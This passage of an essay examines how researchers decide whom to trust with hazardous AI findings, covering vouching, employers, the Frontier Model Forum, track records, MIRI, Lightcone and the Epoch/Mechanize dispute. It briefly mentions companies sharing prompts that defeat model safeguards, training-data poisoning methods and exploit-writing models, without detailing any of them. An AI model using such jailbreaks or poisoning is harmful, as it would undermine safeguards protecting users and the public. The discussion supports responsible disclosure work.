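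This slightly understates Carla's chances, because she may be trustworthy even if somebody along the way made a mistake. If a mistake leaves her no more likely to be trustworthy than a random applicant, and half of all applicants are trustworthy, her overall chance is 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5, or about 86 percent. That is still a poor basis for sharing a dangerous result. The 90 percent assumption is also generous, because Alice has to judge both whether Ben is discreet and whether he judges other people well, which many discreet people do not.

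More recommendations help only if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose again that half of all applicants are trustworthy, and that a voucher recommends 90 percent of the trustworthy ones and 10 percent of the others. After one recommendation, the chance that the applicant is trustworthy is 90 percent. A second, independent recommendation raises it to

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 99 percent.

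But if both vouchers are repeating what Dana told them at a party, the author has only Dana's opinion, and the chance stays at 90 percent. This is easy to miss in a small field, where a good reputation spreads quickly and people sincerely repeat it. The author can guard against this by asking each voucher what they saw firsthand and counting only those who saw something.

People who vouch for a candidate can all make the same mistake, even if each has seen the candidate at work. An opportunist can charm all of them, and people from the same background tend to find the same things reassuring. British intelligence hired Kim Philby, who was already working for the Soviet Union, partly because influential people knew his family.

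Vouchers become more careful when a bad recommendation costs them something. Let b be what a voucher gains by recommending a friend, such as gratitude or a favour in return, c what they lose if the friend proves untrustworthy, and t their estimate of the chance that the friend is trustworthy. Someone who thinks only of their own interest will vouch when b is greater than (1 − t)c, which means when

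t > 1 − b/c.

People will vouch for almost anyone if a bad recommendation would harm them no more than doing the favour benefits them. If the harm would be twice the benefit, they need to be more than 50 percent sure that the recommendation is good, and if it would be ten times the benefit, more than 90 percent sure.

The penalty works only if somebody traces the leak. If only one bad recommendation in five is discovered, a penalty worth ten times the favour deters no more than a certain penalty worth twice the favour, and the voucher again needs to be only 50 percent sure. Leaks of ideas are especially hard to trace, because a rival who has picked up a hint can claim to have worked out the rest alone. A penalty also gives vouchers a reason to keep quiet when they begin to doubt a friend. A network could reduce this problem by excusing vouchers who report their own mistakes.

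Hiring offers some evidence that such incentives matter. In *Who Gets the Job Referral?* (2012), the economists Lori Beaman and Jeremy Magruder let participants in a paid experiment in Kolkata refer people they knew. Participants whose pay depended on how well the person they referred performed were more likely to refer colleagues and less likely to refer relatives. The most able participants also referred better performers when paid this way. But the experimenters could measure performance within hours, while a trust network may not learn for years that it admitted the wrong person.

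### Whom referrals leave out

People tend to associate with others like themselves. Sociologists call this homophily and have found it for age, gender and race. A network that grows by recommendation has the same pattern, even if no member is prejudiced, because members can only vouch for people they have met.

Paying for good referrals doesn't necessarily correct the bias. In *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), Beaman, Magruder and Niall Keleher studied a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi. Men referred few women, although they could find qualified women when asked for female candidates. Paying the men according to how well their referrals performed made no difference. To reach people outside its members' usual circles, a trust network may therefore have to ask for them explicitly.

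People who don't get referrals may already be used to suspicion. *The truth-default is ubiquitous, but some people experience it more than others* (Markowitz, Serota and Levine, 2024) found that most of the 116,914 people surveyed felt trusted. Men, members of minorities in the United States, and people with less education or income were less likely to feel that way. Feeling distrusted doesn't prove that others distrust you, and the survey wasn't about research. But people who expect to be distrusted are less likely to ask a well-connected stranger for an introduction.

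In AI research, a network based on personal acquaintance could exclude a student in Warsaw who can't afford to travel to conferences, or an engineer in Nairobi who found the same weakness in a model as its members but has nobody to tell. Excluding them also makes the network less effective, because the person able to fix a problem may not know anyone in it. Horvitz's group needed the companies that screen DNA orders, whether or not it knew anyone who worked there.

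## What do an employer and a track record show?

When an author and a stranger have no friend in common, the stranger's employer can partly substitute for one. Someone who had never met anybody at a DNA company could still send it a dangerous sequence, trusting it to choose suitable staff and expecting it to face consequences if one of them leaked the file. A track record is another basis for trust, because an author can look up what a stranger has done without knowing anyone who has met them.

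### What an employer adds

Before an engineer starts work, his employer usually interviews him, speaks to his former managers and confirms his qualifications. Some employers also search criminal records. These checks mainly establish that he can do the job and is who he claims to be. The company can learn more once he has started. It decides which files he can open, and it can log what he does with them.

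AI companies also typically make staff sign confidentiality agreements, which friends rarely ask of each other. A company can then sue an engineer who gives its secrets away, and in the United States stealing trade secrets is also a crime.

Companies that share secrets with each other can sign a similar agreement, which makes an organisation with money responsible for a leak. Suppose company A tells company B in confidence about a flaw, and one of B's engineers posts it online. A can normally claim damages from B for breaking its promise, even if B's managers knew nothing about the post. Without a contract, A would have a weaker claim, because British and American courts hold employers liable for harm that employees do in the course of their work, but often not for what employees do purely for themselves, as a spy or a thief does.

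Liability gives B a reason to tell few people. If a leak would cost B $50 million, and each person told adds one percentage point to the chance of a leak, telling one more engineer costs B $500,000 on average. B should tell only engineers whose help is worth more than that. As with vouching, this incentive is weaker when leaks are hard to trace.

Damages can't undo a leak, though. They may make up for lost sales, but no company could pay for the harm done by an epidemic. The company may also have closed by the time the secret gets out. Conjecture, for example, was winding down less than four years after it published its policy.

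### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The main example of trust between AI employers is an agreement among six rivals in the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about dangers specific to frontier models, the most advanced AI models. For now they share it only with each other, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

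The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a track record of safety, which means that it publicly acknowledges the risks, publishes guidelines for reducing them, can show that its reviews may delay or halt a release, and supports safety research, including tests by outsiders. It must also take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

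The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company almost a year behind the leaders can therefore still qualify, but a university department or a small nonprofit can't.

None of these conditions concerns discretion, so a company could publish excellent safety guidelines and still leak. The conditions also apply to companies, but the people who will read the files are employees whom the other members may never have met. If ten people at each of six companies knew a secret, and each was 99 percent likely to keep it, the chance that all 60 kept it would be about 55 percent.

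Members share three kinds of information. The first is vulnerabilities, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards or ways of poisoning its training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help build biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously. The list doesn't include more efficient training methods, which rivals would value.

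Competitors have different aims, so the agreement limits what a member may do with what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. All must serve safety or security. The brief mentions no penalty for other uses.

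Such limits are hard to enforce. A member may use shared information to create training data that closes a known safety gap in its model, and a rival would struggle to tell from outside whether the same data also made the model more capable. Managers who learn that a competitor's next model is unusually good at hacking can't forget it when they plan their own models.

The members report that the arrangement works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that they had exchanged security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. They had also developed guidance and test data for biology and computer security questions that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It didn't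 say how many warnings members had shared, or give an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. Confidentiality may explain these omissions, but without such details outsiders have to rely on the members' own account.

Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee in June that all six companies were party to the agreement (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He added that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow. Antitrust law makes companies wary of exchanging information with competitors, even safety warnings.

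Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies use the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, and the other two declined to comment. The companies warn that the copies may lack safeguards, but US officials also estimate that the practice costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an anonymous source. Since all three lose money to copying, none has much reason to betray the others on this subject. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a member would warn its rivals of a danger when it could profit from keeping quiet.

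### Bad hires, departures and people without an employer

Employers sometimes trust the wrong person. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Tucker (2026) reports in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its own AI models to trace it to the engineer, told the FBI and fired him. The company had no indication that he had taken its models or source code. He has not been convicted, and Forlini (2026) reports in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* that his lawyer described the allegations that way.

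In 2024, a US grand jury indicted a former Google engineer who had joined the company in 2019. According to JURIST's *DOJ indicts former Google employee for stealing AI for China-owned companies* (2024), prosecutors alleged that he had moved AI secrets to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies.

If these accusations are true, neither company's hiring checks prevented the problem, and no hiring check could catch someone who became disloyal later. But OpenAI found the device, identified a suspect and had the FBI arrest him within about ten days, which a circle of friends could hardly have done. An employer's main advantage may be that it can investigate people after it has trusted them.

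Loyal employees leave too, and they take what they know with them. If, for example, 15 percent of staff leave each year, about four in ten of the people who know a secret today will have left within three years. Their confidentiality agreements may still bind them, but their old employer can't hear what they tell new colleagues, and they may use an idea without remembering where they got it. Many leading AI companies are in California, where the law voids almost all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor.

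Agreements between companies have the same gap. Suppose an engineer at Meta learns through the Forum about a flaw in an OpenAI model, then joins a start-up that isn't a member. She still owes Meta confidentiality, but the start-up hasn't agreed to keep the information confidential, and OpenAI may never hear that she has moved.

Independent researchers have no institution behind them. Somebody living on a grant can sign a confidentiality agreement, but probably has no security team and couldn't pay large damages. The Frontier Model Forum has begun to consider people outside its membership. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a scheme for deciding which results of biological safety tests should go to the public, which only to trusted networks of experts, and which to nobody outside the company. But the Forum's next planned step in sharing under the 2025 agreement is a trial that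 starts with other frontier AI companies.

Outsiders can get more access when an organisation backs them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the same level of access as employees and gave up any veto over what they publish, according to Linford (2026) in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*. An equally capable researcher working alone would have had no organisation to vouch for them. Requiring an employer can therefore exclude people who are useful precisely because they don't depend on a company for their salary.

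### What a track record leaves out

A person's publications are good evidence of skill. Readers who don't know the author can still check a proof, run the code or see whether other people have built on the result. Publications also show a little about judgement, since an expert may notice that the author left out a hazardous detail.

Keeping a secret, however, leaves no public record. Someone who has kept five dangerous secrets for ten years looks the same as someone who has never been told one. Outsiders learn who failed to keep a secret only if someone traces the leak.

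Even a complete list of the secrets a person has kept would have to be very long to prove much. Suppose someone has kept n secrets without a single leak. The record rules out a leak rate of p or more, with 95 percent confidence, once

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

A group of ten has a 90 percent chance of keeping one secret if each member is 99 percent reliable. To show that they are at least that reliable, a person would need to have kept about 300 secrets. If the owners of the secrets discover only one leak in five, the number rises to about 1,500, which is more than almost anyone has been trusted with.

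A long list of publications may even be a reason for caution. A scientist with 12 papers in two years is probably capable, but she may also find it hard to keep a result private, especially if her next job depends on publishing. A colleague who published nothing may have kept important results secret, or may not have had any.

Once a secret is public, people can sometimes show that they had kept it. A security researcher's published account of a flaw, for example, may give the date of the original private report. Similarly, after its paper came out, Horvitz's group could show that it had kept the work confidential for ten months.

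A researcher can also publish a hash of a document, a short code computed from the text. Readers can't practically reconstruct the text from the hash. When she releases the document, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that she had written the document by the date she published the hash. This proves that she had the idea by then, but not that she kept it secret.

### Judging secret work at MIRI

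A track record is hardest to use when most of a person's recent work is secret. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded to study how to make advanced AI safe, announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default. Donors and recruits then had to decide whether to trust work they couldn't see. They could still read Yudkowsky's earlier public writing, which explained at length why advanced AI might be hard to control. People argued online about how much that writing should count.

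One critic complained that MIRI withheld its supposedly dangerous ideas, so nobody could check them, and that from outside it seemed to have produced very little. A defender conceded that secrecy lets people lie about their private insights without being held to account, but thought society still needed some way to fund research that is too dangerous to share. Yudkowsky had shown insight in public and declared that he meant to solve the problem, and in return effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort where they will do the most good, had more or less given him tenure. The defender considered this the next best thing to seeing the dangerous work itself.

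The defender distinguished funding researchers from deferring to them. A donor who funds secret research is betting that it will produce something useful, as a university does when it gives a professor tenure. Accepting the researcher's conclusions or following their instructions is different if these rest on work nobody else can examine. This distinction is the most useful part of the argument because it lets a donor support secret work without treating secrecy as a sign of authority.

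The critic didn't object to tenure either, but thought outsiders should put almost no weight on claims to possess a secret that could lead to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Many AI researchers claim to have such secrets, and many of them have fairly impressive achievements. Suppose that one claimant in 1,000 is right, and that an impressive public record is 20 times as common among those who are right as among the rest. The chance that a claimant with such a record is right is then

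20 / (20 + 999) ≈ 2 percent.

The record makes the claim about 20 times as likely, and the claim is still almost certainly false.

The critic suggested three ways to provide better evidence. Researchers could demonstrate what their secret makes possible, let an outsider evaluate it in confidence, or do public work that is impressive in the same way as the secret is supposed to be. Each has a drawback. A demonstration reveals that something can be done, which may be much of the secret. An outside evaluator is one more person who knows the secret. Public work is useful evidence only if it takes the same skill as the secret work, and explaining clearly why a problem is hard takes a different skill from solving it.

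At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders reported that its secret research had largely failed. Donors weren't necessarily wrong to fund it, since ambitious research often fails, but anyone who had taken the secrecy as a sign of a breakthrough was mistaken. Even if Yudkowsky's essays had been perfect evidence of his insight, a donor could have learned almost nothing from them about whether he and his colleagues could keep a secret.

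### Authorising security researchers

Track records are more informative in computer security, where researchers routinely handle dangerous knowledge and later publish it. A 2025 proposal for "differential access" would let AI developers give security researchers tools that are withheld from the public. These tools are dual-use, so they can help both attackers and defenders. For example, if an AI model writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, a defender can use it to prove that the flaw is serious and a criminal can use it to break in.

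The proposal's main argument is that refusing everyone access doesn't stop determined attackers. They can download free models slightly less capable than the best, steal a better one or, if they work for an intelligence service, perhaps build their own. Meanwhile, law-abiding defenders go without the tools. The proposal therefore recommends that developers promote low-risk tools widely, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to all but a few defenders.

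Security researchers fall into the middle group. Under the proposal, many "white-hat" hackers, who look for flaws to get them fixed, could use tools such as exploit generators to make open-source software safer. Developers would monitor their use and could require stricter identity checks before granting access. The proposal ranks defenders by how securely they can use the technology and how much other people depend on the systems they protect. A good employer can help with both, but a person can meet either standard without one.

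Security researchers can often document their track record. Public databases list known flaws, software makers credit the people who reported them, and bug-bounty programmes, which pay for such reports, keep each person's submission history. Someone who has repeatedly waited for a fix before publishing has shown discretion as well as skill. But a patient attacker can also build a good record. Someone helped maintain the XZ Utils compression software for about two years before hiding a back door in it.

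Under this proposal, developers can tolerate more mistakes than an author who shares a dangerous paper, because they can cut off a hacker who starts attacking a hospital. However, the proposal adds administration, and some defenders may not bother to apply. AI companies have since introduced their own verification schemes.

Employment and track record can favour different people. Suppose an AI company has one place left for an outsider to use a model that writes exploits. One applicant joined a large bank's security team three months ago. The bank has checked her background and would pay for any damage if she misused the model, but she has never reported a flaw. The other applicant works alone in Jakarta. He has reported 40 serious flaws over eight years and waited for a fix each time, but he has no employer and couldn't pay for damage himself.

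The bank's employee is the safer choice if the company mainly fears a loss that money could repair. If it fears an attack whose harm no payment could repair, the bank's liability matters much less, and the hacker's eight years of restraint are better evidence. The hacker is also more likely to find something with the model.

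## What does membership of the effective altruist or rationalist community show?

Many of the people who worry about sensitive AI research know one another through two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their careers and donations. Rationalists try to reason more accurately and notice their own biases, and many of them meet on LessWrong, a website that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. Neither community keeps a list of members. Roughly, people belong to one if they have read its essays, go to its events and have friends who do the same. An author who trusts a stranger for being an effective altruist is mostly hoping that they share the same goals.

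### Why early AI safety work ran through them

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, modern alignment research grew from Yudkowsky's work, and many prominent researchers credit his essays or his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them in. A few established academics took up the subject too. Bostrom wrote in 2003 about an imaginary AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a research centre at Berkeley. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

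Government agencies that fund science had little interest in alignment research, so organisations working on it turned to donors who feared AI, many of whom had strong ties to effective altruism. For years, the effective altruist and rationalist communities were almost the only places where someone who wanted to work on alignment could find colleagues, advice and a grant. In 2022, Conjecture considered four outsiders to advise on its secrets, and all four wrote regularly on the communities' websites.

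Most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area now have close friends or partners at other safety organisations or at AI companies. These ties save time on vetting. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to message somebody he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". But the ties make recommendations less independent than they seem.

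The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires newcomers to earn "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting a lot of good alignment research on LessWrong. Working on alignment for a living isn't enough. This requirement is a sensible way to find people who can write good posts, but like any track record, a posting history is poor evidence of discretion.

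### What a demanding group screens out

Some religious groups have strange and apparently wasteful rules, yet they thrive. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, offered an economic explanation that doesn't assume members are irrational. He treated a religion as a club whose benefits depend on what the other members put in. A congregation is worth more to each worshipper if the others turn up, sing and visit the sick. Free-riders, who enjoy all this but contribute little, make it worth less and are hard to identify. But a group can demand something everybody can see, such as wearing odd clothes or giving up alcohol.

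Suppose a group full of free-riders is worth 3 to a committed member, and would be worth 10 without them. The leaders introduce a rule that achieves nothing in itself and reduces each member's benefit by 6. A half-committed person would get only 4 from the improved group, which is less than the 6 he would lose, so he leaves. The committed member gets 10 − 6 = 4, which is more than the 3 she had before.

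Such rules also change how the remaining members behave. People who look odd to outsiders find outside friendships and jobs less rewarding, so they put more time into the group. In a laboratory game, players could join groups that paid a lower return on the money they kept for themselves. Free-riders tended not to join, and players who did had more reason to contribute to the common pool.

If a trust network borrowed this filter, it would work worst on the people an author fears most. A burden of 6 keeps out anyone who expects to gain less than 6, but an opportunist who expects to gain 100 from a secret will still wear the odd clothes. A better filter would be harder on insincere people than on sincere ones. Giving a tenth of one's income to charity, as many effective altruists pledge to do, does this to some extent, because people who care about the charity get something for their money.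 It still wouldn't deter someone hoping to get a secret worth millions.

Strictness may also encourage people to pretend to agree. Friends tend to hide their disagreements, and someone whose home and job depend on the same community has even more to lose by speaking up.

The historical evidence comes from communes, where members live and work together and are tempted to leave the hard work to others. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) uses records of the rituals and restrictions that 83 American communes of the 19th century imposed on their members. The more demanding communes lasted longer, but only among the religious ones. This is a problem for applying the theory to effective altruists and rationalists, since both communities are secular.

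Even religion's advantage for a commune's survival is uncertain. Bader, Mencken and Parker studied 454 modern American communes in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* and noted that earlier findings typically came from comparing religion and survival without controlling for other factors. When they controlled for these, religion had no significant direct effect. Survival did depend on a commune's population, its age and whether it owned its land. Perhaps people who own something together have a practical reason to make the arrangement work, whatever they believe. A commune can also last for decades without its members having to keep a secret, so these studies are at best indirect evidence about discretion.

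### What joining cost before and after the field had money

Worrying about AI used to carry a stigma much like the one Iannaccone described. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics felt the suspicion you feel toward somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". A young researcher who chose the subject risked looking like a crank to potential employers. There was little money in it, and many effective altruists gave away part of what they had. These drawbacks would have put off most people who wanted an ordinary career, though nobody designed them as a test.

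Then the field became respectable and comparatively rich. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder with roots in effective altruism. It gave more than $205 million to work on the transition to powerful AI between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

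Membership could become much weaker evidence that a stranger shares a community's aims once joining brings grants and jobs. In an invented example, 1,000 people are considering joining a community, of whom 100 share its aims and 900 mainly want a good career. When joining requires sacrifice, 80 of the first group and 45 of the second join, so 64 percent of members share the community's aims. With grants and jobs on offer, all 100 of the first group and 450 of the second join, and the share falls to 18 percent, though the original members are as sincere as before.

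Nobody has measured what proportion of newcomers are sincere. More people may have applied to MATS because the danger from AI now seems more real, in which case the newcomers could be as sincere as the pioneers. High industry salaries also mean that some students now make a financial sacrifice. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so a student who could have taken a typical job there gives up about four-fifths of the pay. An author who wants to know whether someone shares their aims could learn more from a job that person turned down than from the meetings they attended.

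### The Lightcone Offices

One of the best accounts of this change comes from Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, who had to decide whom to admit to its offices. Lightcone opened the offices in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on threats to human survival, most of them effective altruists or rationalists, so membership of the community could now bring free workspace and food. About 100 people had more or less permanent access, and Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 used the offices in all, including guests and people who came to parties. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or roughly $1,100 for each person with permanent access.

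The offices closed in March 2023. Habryka and Pace had explained why to users in January, in messages they later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Pace described three considerations that had decided who got in. He and his colleagues invited people whose work they respected. They also invited people in good standing, meaning that others read their research, they had a major grant, or they ran or worked for an organisation that had achieved a lot. They kept out people who had violated important norms, for example by lying or by sexual assault, and people whom many others would find frightening or unpleasant to work near.

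Pace had relied mainly on good standing in his choices over the last year, but he no longer trusted it. He thought that relying on it increasingly let in people who were not there because they cared about ethics and whose work, as far as he knew, was not especially good. Many had come for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant people, or because they had noticed money being handed out with few questions asked. One regular user told him that newcomers who were curious about the research asked the same questions as those working out how to get rewarded, so it was often impossible to tell them apart. One newcomer said he was looking for the next Yudkowsky or Christiano. When Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities he wanted, he admitted that he didn't know much about Yudkowsky and was repeating a colleague.

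A grant from a respected funder is a form of vouching, and this is probably how the standard slipped. If Lightcone admits a person because a funder supported him, and the funder supported him partly because he belonged to the right social circles, each is relying on the other's judgement. Pace proposed getting to know people first. Instead of a programme that brought in many visitors for two and a half months, he would have preferred a four-day workshop, after which Lightcone could invest in a few of the best.

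Habryka worried more about the people he had kept out. He had given in to strong social pressure to exclude "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and came to think this was probably a terrible mistake. Social ease has little to do with discretion or judgement, and a skilled opportunist is likely to have it. Habryka also thought the offices had reinforced a hierarchy based on things he didn't much care about. Although he was well connected, he had begun to worry about being left out of an important inner circle.

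After the collapse of FTX, whose founder had been a celebrated effective altruist, Habryka also wrote that he could judge the moral character of Anthropic's leaders only marginally better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders. If he couldn't judge them well after almost a decade of building the community's institutions, a newcomer who relied on a leader's membership of the community had little chance of doing so.

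These are the opinions of two disillusioned people. Most of the messages were written a few months after the FTX scandal, but Habryka wrote his remarks about awkward people and inner circles in October 2022, before it broke. He suspected that he might partly be missing the smaller, less professional community he had joined, and inventing clever reasons for feeling that way. Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other users, and became more hopeful because he heard of benefits he hadn't known about. The offices also provided workspace, and nobody claimed that a keycard entitled its holder to see dangerous research.

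The careerists who troubled Pace may even have been better at keeping secrets than the idealists. Somebody who wants a long career in a small field has a reputation to protect, while somebody who cares only about preventing a catastrophe might leak a company's secret if he became convinced that publishing it would help. So an author can't assume that the most devoted people are the most discreet.

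Lightcone later focused on Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley that mostly hosts events and programmes and has 10 to 20 permanent residents, including the Lightcone team. Lightcone said that charging for most things there had made relations less strange and less sycophantic. Guests who pay have less reason to flatter the host. Lightcone also described Lighthaven as more selective but less insular, because it holds large events for people from neighbouring communities. A network could copy this by keeping its inner group small while talking widely about anything that isn't sensitive.

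### Secrecy rules that newcomers could not learn

Effective altruists who work on preventing engineered pandemics have had more practice with dangerous information than most people in AI. In the summer of 2023 a researcher in the field complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that newcomers had no good way to learn what they were allowed to discuss. The post, *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, is unusually frank about Open Philanthropy, a powerful funder that was paying for the researcher's own work.

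She wrote that Open Philanthropy controlled essentially all efforts to build the field among effective altruists, and that its staff were especially cautious about information hazards. They were also very busy, so few newcomers had enough private conversation with them to learn their reasoning, let alone criticise it. Senior people disagreed about what was hazardous. They also couldn't always correct a junior colleague, because explaining why a fact is dangerous may make it more dangerous. Newcomers therefore deferred to rules they didn't understand.

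One effect was that newcomers crowded into a few approved projects. A biosecurity researcher who read a draft said that junior people kept asking whether he would work on protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if these were the only options. The author had herself chosen protective equipment out of deference, and she used it to show why secrecy makes priorities hard to check. Powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population, at $500 each, would cost $40 billion. They last about five years, so a permanent stockpile would cost about $8 billion a year before storage. Judging whether that is worthwhile requires knowing how bad an engineered pandemic could be and how well respirators would work in it, but people avoid discussing the details that would settle this.

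One of her mentors said that advocates who couldn't give their full reasons for a policy were also making outsiders suspicious of effective altruists. A commenter replied that most such policies could be defended with less hazardous arguments, since natural pandemics and laboratory accidents already justify them. That is good practical advice, but it may not remove the suspicion, because an official who learns that an advocate was moved by reasons he wasn't told will wonder what else the advocate is withholding.

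The author suggested a manual, a trusted person whom newcomers could text with questions, and a private online forum. The person who led biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funder, replied that information hazards were only one cause of the field's opacity. They said that organisations also kept quiet because of lack of time, delicate relationships with donors and worries about publicity, which were easier to overcome, and that Effective Giving itself could share much more. This matters because outsiders tend to assume that organisations in a field like this are secretive because their information is dangerous.

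Tessa Alexanian and Chris Bakerlee, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had written guidance for reading groups after finding themselves repeating the same advice to newcomers. Alexanian joined the discussion and said that people she respected would object to the guidance for opposing reasons. Some wanted stricter written policies instead of personal advice, some thought so much caution encouraged deference, and others thought it drew attention to the existence of dangerous information. The author complained that the guidance didn't explain what people could put in a blog post or shared document, or type into a chatbot.

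Wider opinion is also unsettled. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked biosecurity experts how to manage the problem, and the replies in its *Anonymous answers* ranged from limiting secrecy so that people can solve problems to handling information sensitively for the sake of diplomacy.

A candidate for an author's trust network who comes from the community has therefore probably learned to be cautious in general, but may not know which facts need caution. People learn that judgement by working closely with somebody who has it, and only a few newcomers had the chance. Another effective altruist recalled that a biosecurity specialist was seriously worried about information hazards if certain researchers entered the field, even though they were known effective altruists with good reputations. The specialist evidently didn't regard membership as enough.

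Secrecy also makes it harder for junior researchers to prove themselves. One commenter had avoided work that could serve both defence and attack, partly because he didn't know how to share it selectively. Others might never be able to show an employer their best work. A cautious newcomer can therefore lack both the senior contacts and the publications that would lead a network to admit her.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

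In April 2025 members quarrelled publicly over what they owed one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI and forecasts its progress, had received money from Open Philanthropy and had raised funds and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum. Three of its staff, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, left to found Mechanize, a start-up that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could eventually do every job in the economy. Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director from the beginning.

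This looked like a betrayal to people who wanted AI to slow down. Barnett said a prominent effective altruist had called him a "sellout and traitor". The most specific charge was that the founders had taken money meant for AI safety and were now using the results to speed AI up. The person who spelled it out on the forum admitted he didn't know exactly which results Mechanize was using, and later corrected his description of what the funders had wanted.

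A more careful critic argued that the founders had damaged shared trust. Forecasting organisations benefit from hiring people who doubt that AI is dangerous, because a staff of believers will tend to confirm its own fears. They also need outsiders to speak freely to them. Both become harder if sceptics use what they learn to make money by accelerating AI, because funders will become warier, colleagues will say less, and other sceptics will find it harder to get hired.

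Barnett denied that he had broken any promise. He said he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI down and that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary contained no such condition. He also said that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding and did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. He thought it absurd that being paid from a donor's grant should bind him to the donor's opinions for life. The critic replied that "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett asked for evidence that he had done anything improper, and nobody in the exchange gave any.

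Both had a point about the denial. A person can't easily prove that he isn't using what he knows, and it would be unfair to treat every accusation as true until he does. But a researcher who has spent years measuring what AI systems can do has surely learned something useful to a company that trains them, even if he took no files.

Other participants tried to find a rule between lifelong loyalty and no loyalty at all. One suggested an obligation that expires, like government limits on what officials may do after they leave. He said most people would think less of a lawyer who learned her trade at an environmental charity and then went straight to a timber company for more money, although he wasn't convinced that Barnett's case was comparable. An Epoch employee objected that people will naturally use what they learn for purposes they believe in, and that screening out those who might disagree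 would create an intellectual bubble.

The sharpest objection distinguished a duty to keep particular information secret, such as a doctor's duty not to reveal a patient's records, from a far broader duty never to use anything one has learned against the interests of the people who taught it. Under the broader duty, for example, employees who left OpenAI because they feared its technology could use their experience only in ways OpenAI approved of. Few of Mechanize's critics would have accepted that. The objector argued that if their real complaint was that accelerating AI is reckless, they should have said so instead of calling it a breach of trust.

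In a trust network, the first duty is discretion and the second is close to sharing aims. The quarrel was almost entirely about aims. People disagreed fiercely about whether the three had turned against a common purpose, but no participant showed that any of the three had repeated a secret. A discreet member can still use what he learns in confidence to bring about what the sharer most wanted to prevent.

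The three had not hidden their views. One forum member listened to three podcasts with Epoch staff and concluded that the founders had never accepted the usual arguments about AI's dangers. In one of the podcasts, recorded before they left, Barnett and Erdil came close to laughing at those arguments. The podcasts were a better guide to their aims than the fact that Epoch recruited on the Effective Altruism Forum. But an organisation that asks a community for money and staff can expect people to assume it has some sympathy with the community's aims unless it tells them otherwise.

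People who start out in good faith can also change their aims later. Jaime Sevilla, co-founder and director of Epoch, said that he had set out to gather evidence about AI and its risks and had become more sceptical of the danger as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. In February 2023 Epoch was seeking enough money to last until September 2025. One commenter asked whether an organisation whose views change during such a period should offer to return unspent money.

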